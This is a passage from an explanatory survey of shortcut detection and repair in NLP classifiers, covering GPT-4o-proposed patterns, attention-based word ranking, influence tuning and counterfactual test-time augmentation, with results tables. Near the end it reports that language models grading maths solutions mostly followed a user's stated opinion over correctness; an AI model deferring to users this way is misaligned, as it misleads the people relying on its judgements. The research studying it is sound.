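In CivilComments, the collection of comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so by the argument about sentiment words, insults should have had little effect. A comment that is toxic without any insult may be harder to recognise. As with the internal features in SHIFT, a person still has to decide whether the model should use these words.

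### What a language model can propose

Every candidate has to fit into a line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. The method is also limited to patterns that GPT-4o proposes. Ravuru and Srivastava say that their procedure independently rediscovered the known overlap and negation shortcuts, but they gave GPT-4o word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code may check. Four of the ten final patterns are of these two kinds. GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of MNLI's well-known artefacts.

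When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o, the candidates included nine of the ten patterns. This makes the method easier to reproduce, but doesn't remove the hint. A more direct test of discovery would use new data with an unusual relation planted between the two sentences, and instructions that don't mention anything like it.

### Finding candidates with attributions and a second corpus

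Candidate shortcuts can also come from the model. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) started with the words that received the most attention in BERT's last layer, averaged over a corpus. They then ran the same model on a second corpus for the same task and kept the words that mattered much more in the first. With film and restaurant reviews, this should keep "Spielberg", which should matter only for films, and drop "great", which should matter for both.

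This comparison also flags legitimate words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious" for restaurants. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept the word if this changed the model's accuracy. The table shows how many of the 50 highest-ranked words crowdworkers judged to be shortcuts.

| After this step | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
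| Attention | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Comparison with a second corpus | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

The crowdworkers judged whether a word determines the sentiment of the sentences it appears in, and the word counted as a shortcut if they answered "no". "Burgers", "patio" and the brand name "Cuisinart" all qualify, but any neutral word that the model ignores would also qualify. The evidence that the model relies on a word comes from the synonym step, whose edits are cruder than those in *UNMASK*. In one example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, but it also produced the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh".

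The method needs a reference corpus in which the shortcut doesn't work. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such a corpus is hard to find when the shortcut comes from a common way of collecting data. If crowdworkers used "never" to write contradictions in two NLI datasets, the word would be important in both and look legitimate. On the other hand, attention can pick out words that a language model might never propose, such as the kitchen brand "Zojirushi".

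In a dataset where gender predicted whether a doctor was a surgeon, six of the ten highest-ranked words referred to gender. Masking them in training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, so the model had clearly used these words. But the gap shrank mostly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

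If a diagnosis is right, making the model rely less on the cue should improve its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained their models together with a small model that sees only the confirmed patterns, so that learning those patterns helps the main model less during training. In the best version, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and its MNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

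The gain on HANS is weaker support for the overlap diagnosis than it seems. In a simpler version of the repair, BERT reached 63.8% with the patterns from *UNMASK* and 60.5% with a list of ten single words strongly associated with labels. Such a list can't express overlap, yet it produced about 8 of the 11 points gained. (The single-word result comes from only one training run.)

Another repair retrained only BERT's last layer on balanced groups of examples. It reduced the shifts from editing by 62% but did not improve accuracy on HANS. A model can therefore become much less sensitive to the edits and still make the mistakes that prompted the diagnosis.

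#### Changing which examples are influential

Instance attributions can also guide a repair. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) trained BERT to distinguish short sentences from long ones. In 90% of the training examples, short sentences began with "Negative." and long ones with "Positive.", so BERT could rely on the first word instead of the length. In the test data, the first word did not predict the length.

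They measured influence as the cosine between the loss gradients of two examples. For a given example, they compared training examples with the same label and the same first word against those with the same label and the other first word. If BERT used only length, both groups should be about equally influential. Influence tuning alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce the squared gap:

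J = (average influence with the same cue − average influence with a different cue)²

The gap fell from 0.093 with ordinary training to 0.035. A control model trained without the added words had a gap of 0.019, so a small gap alone isn't evidence of a shortcut.

The second task in the table was to detect whether a sentence's main verb ends in "-ing". In 99.7% of its training data, the order of "the" and "a" gave the same answer.

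| Training | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Cue removed from the data | 85.0% | not reported |

Adversarial training penalises BERT when a second classifier can recover the cue from BERT's representations. Embedding tuning is like influence tuning but compares BERT's final representations of the examples instead of their gradients.

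On sentence length, influence tuning closed 78% of the difference in influence gap between the ordinary model and the control, but only half of the difference in accuracy. The improvement supports the diagnosis that BERT used the first word. Embedding tuning worked better on this task, however, so the result doesn't show that influence is an especially good way to detect the shortcut. Han and Tsvetkov also had to label the cue in advance, though labels for 5% of the examples were enough for a smaller gain. Repeating the tuning with an irrelevant cue, such as whether a sentence contains a comma, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training steps.

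#### Averaging over edited inputs

A user who can't retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of the input for each value of a known cue, run the model on all of them and average the predictions:

f(x) = Σ wₛ · p(x with the cue set to s)

The analysis assumes that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. Changing the cue then multiplies the model's odds by a factor that depends only on the training data. Suppose that 95% of attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of paralegals are women. If a biography's content alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for "attorney", or 80%, the model multiplies those odds by 19 for a man, giving a probability of 98.7%, and divides them by 19 for a woman, giving 17.4%.

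The simple average is 58%, which is the same for both genders and ranks biographies correctly but is too close to 50%. Weighting the male version at 77%, the share of men among training biographies with this content, gives the correct 80%. A user doesn't know that share, so Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model assigns to each edited text, and return to equal weights if simple checks suggest the estimate is unreliable.

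They tested six language models with up to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to grade maths solutions that came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", and the other was to tell attorneys from paralegals. They reversed the link between cue and label in the test data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, for models that learned to predict both the text and its label.

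| Method | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

The score of 0.062 means the fine-tuned models almost always preferred the wrong solution because they followed the user's opinion. Models without fine-tuning scored only 0.113, so the experiment was not the only cause of this behavior. Equal weights raised the score to 0.609. For occupations, the same models improved only from 0.762 to 0.792, which suggests that they relied much less on gender than on the user's opinion.

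The opinions are ideal for this test because software can swap them without changing the maths problem. Gender is harder to edit, and the team used another language model, Claude Opus, to do it. The method doesn't suit lexical overlap, which has no interchangeable labels like "man" and "woman". Any edit that changes how many words two sentences share also changes something else in them.
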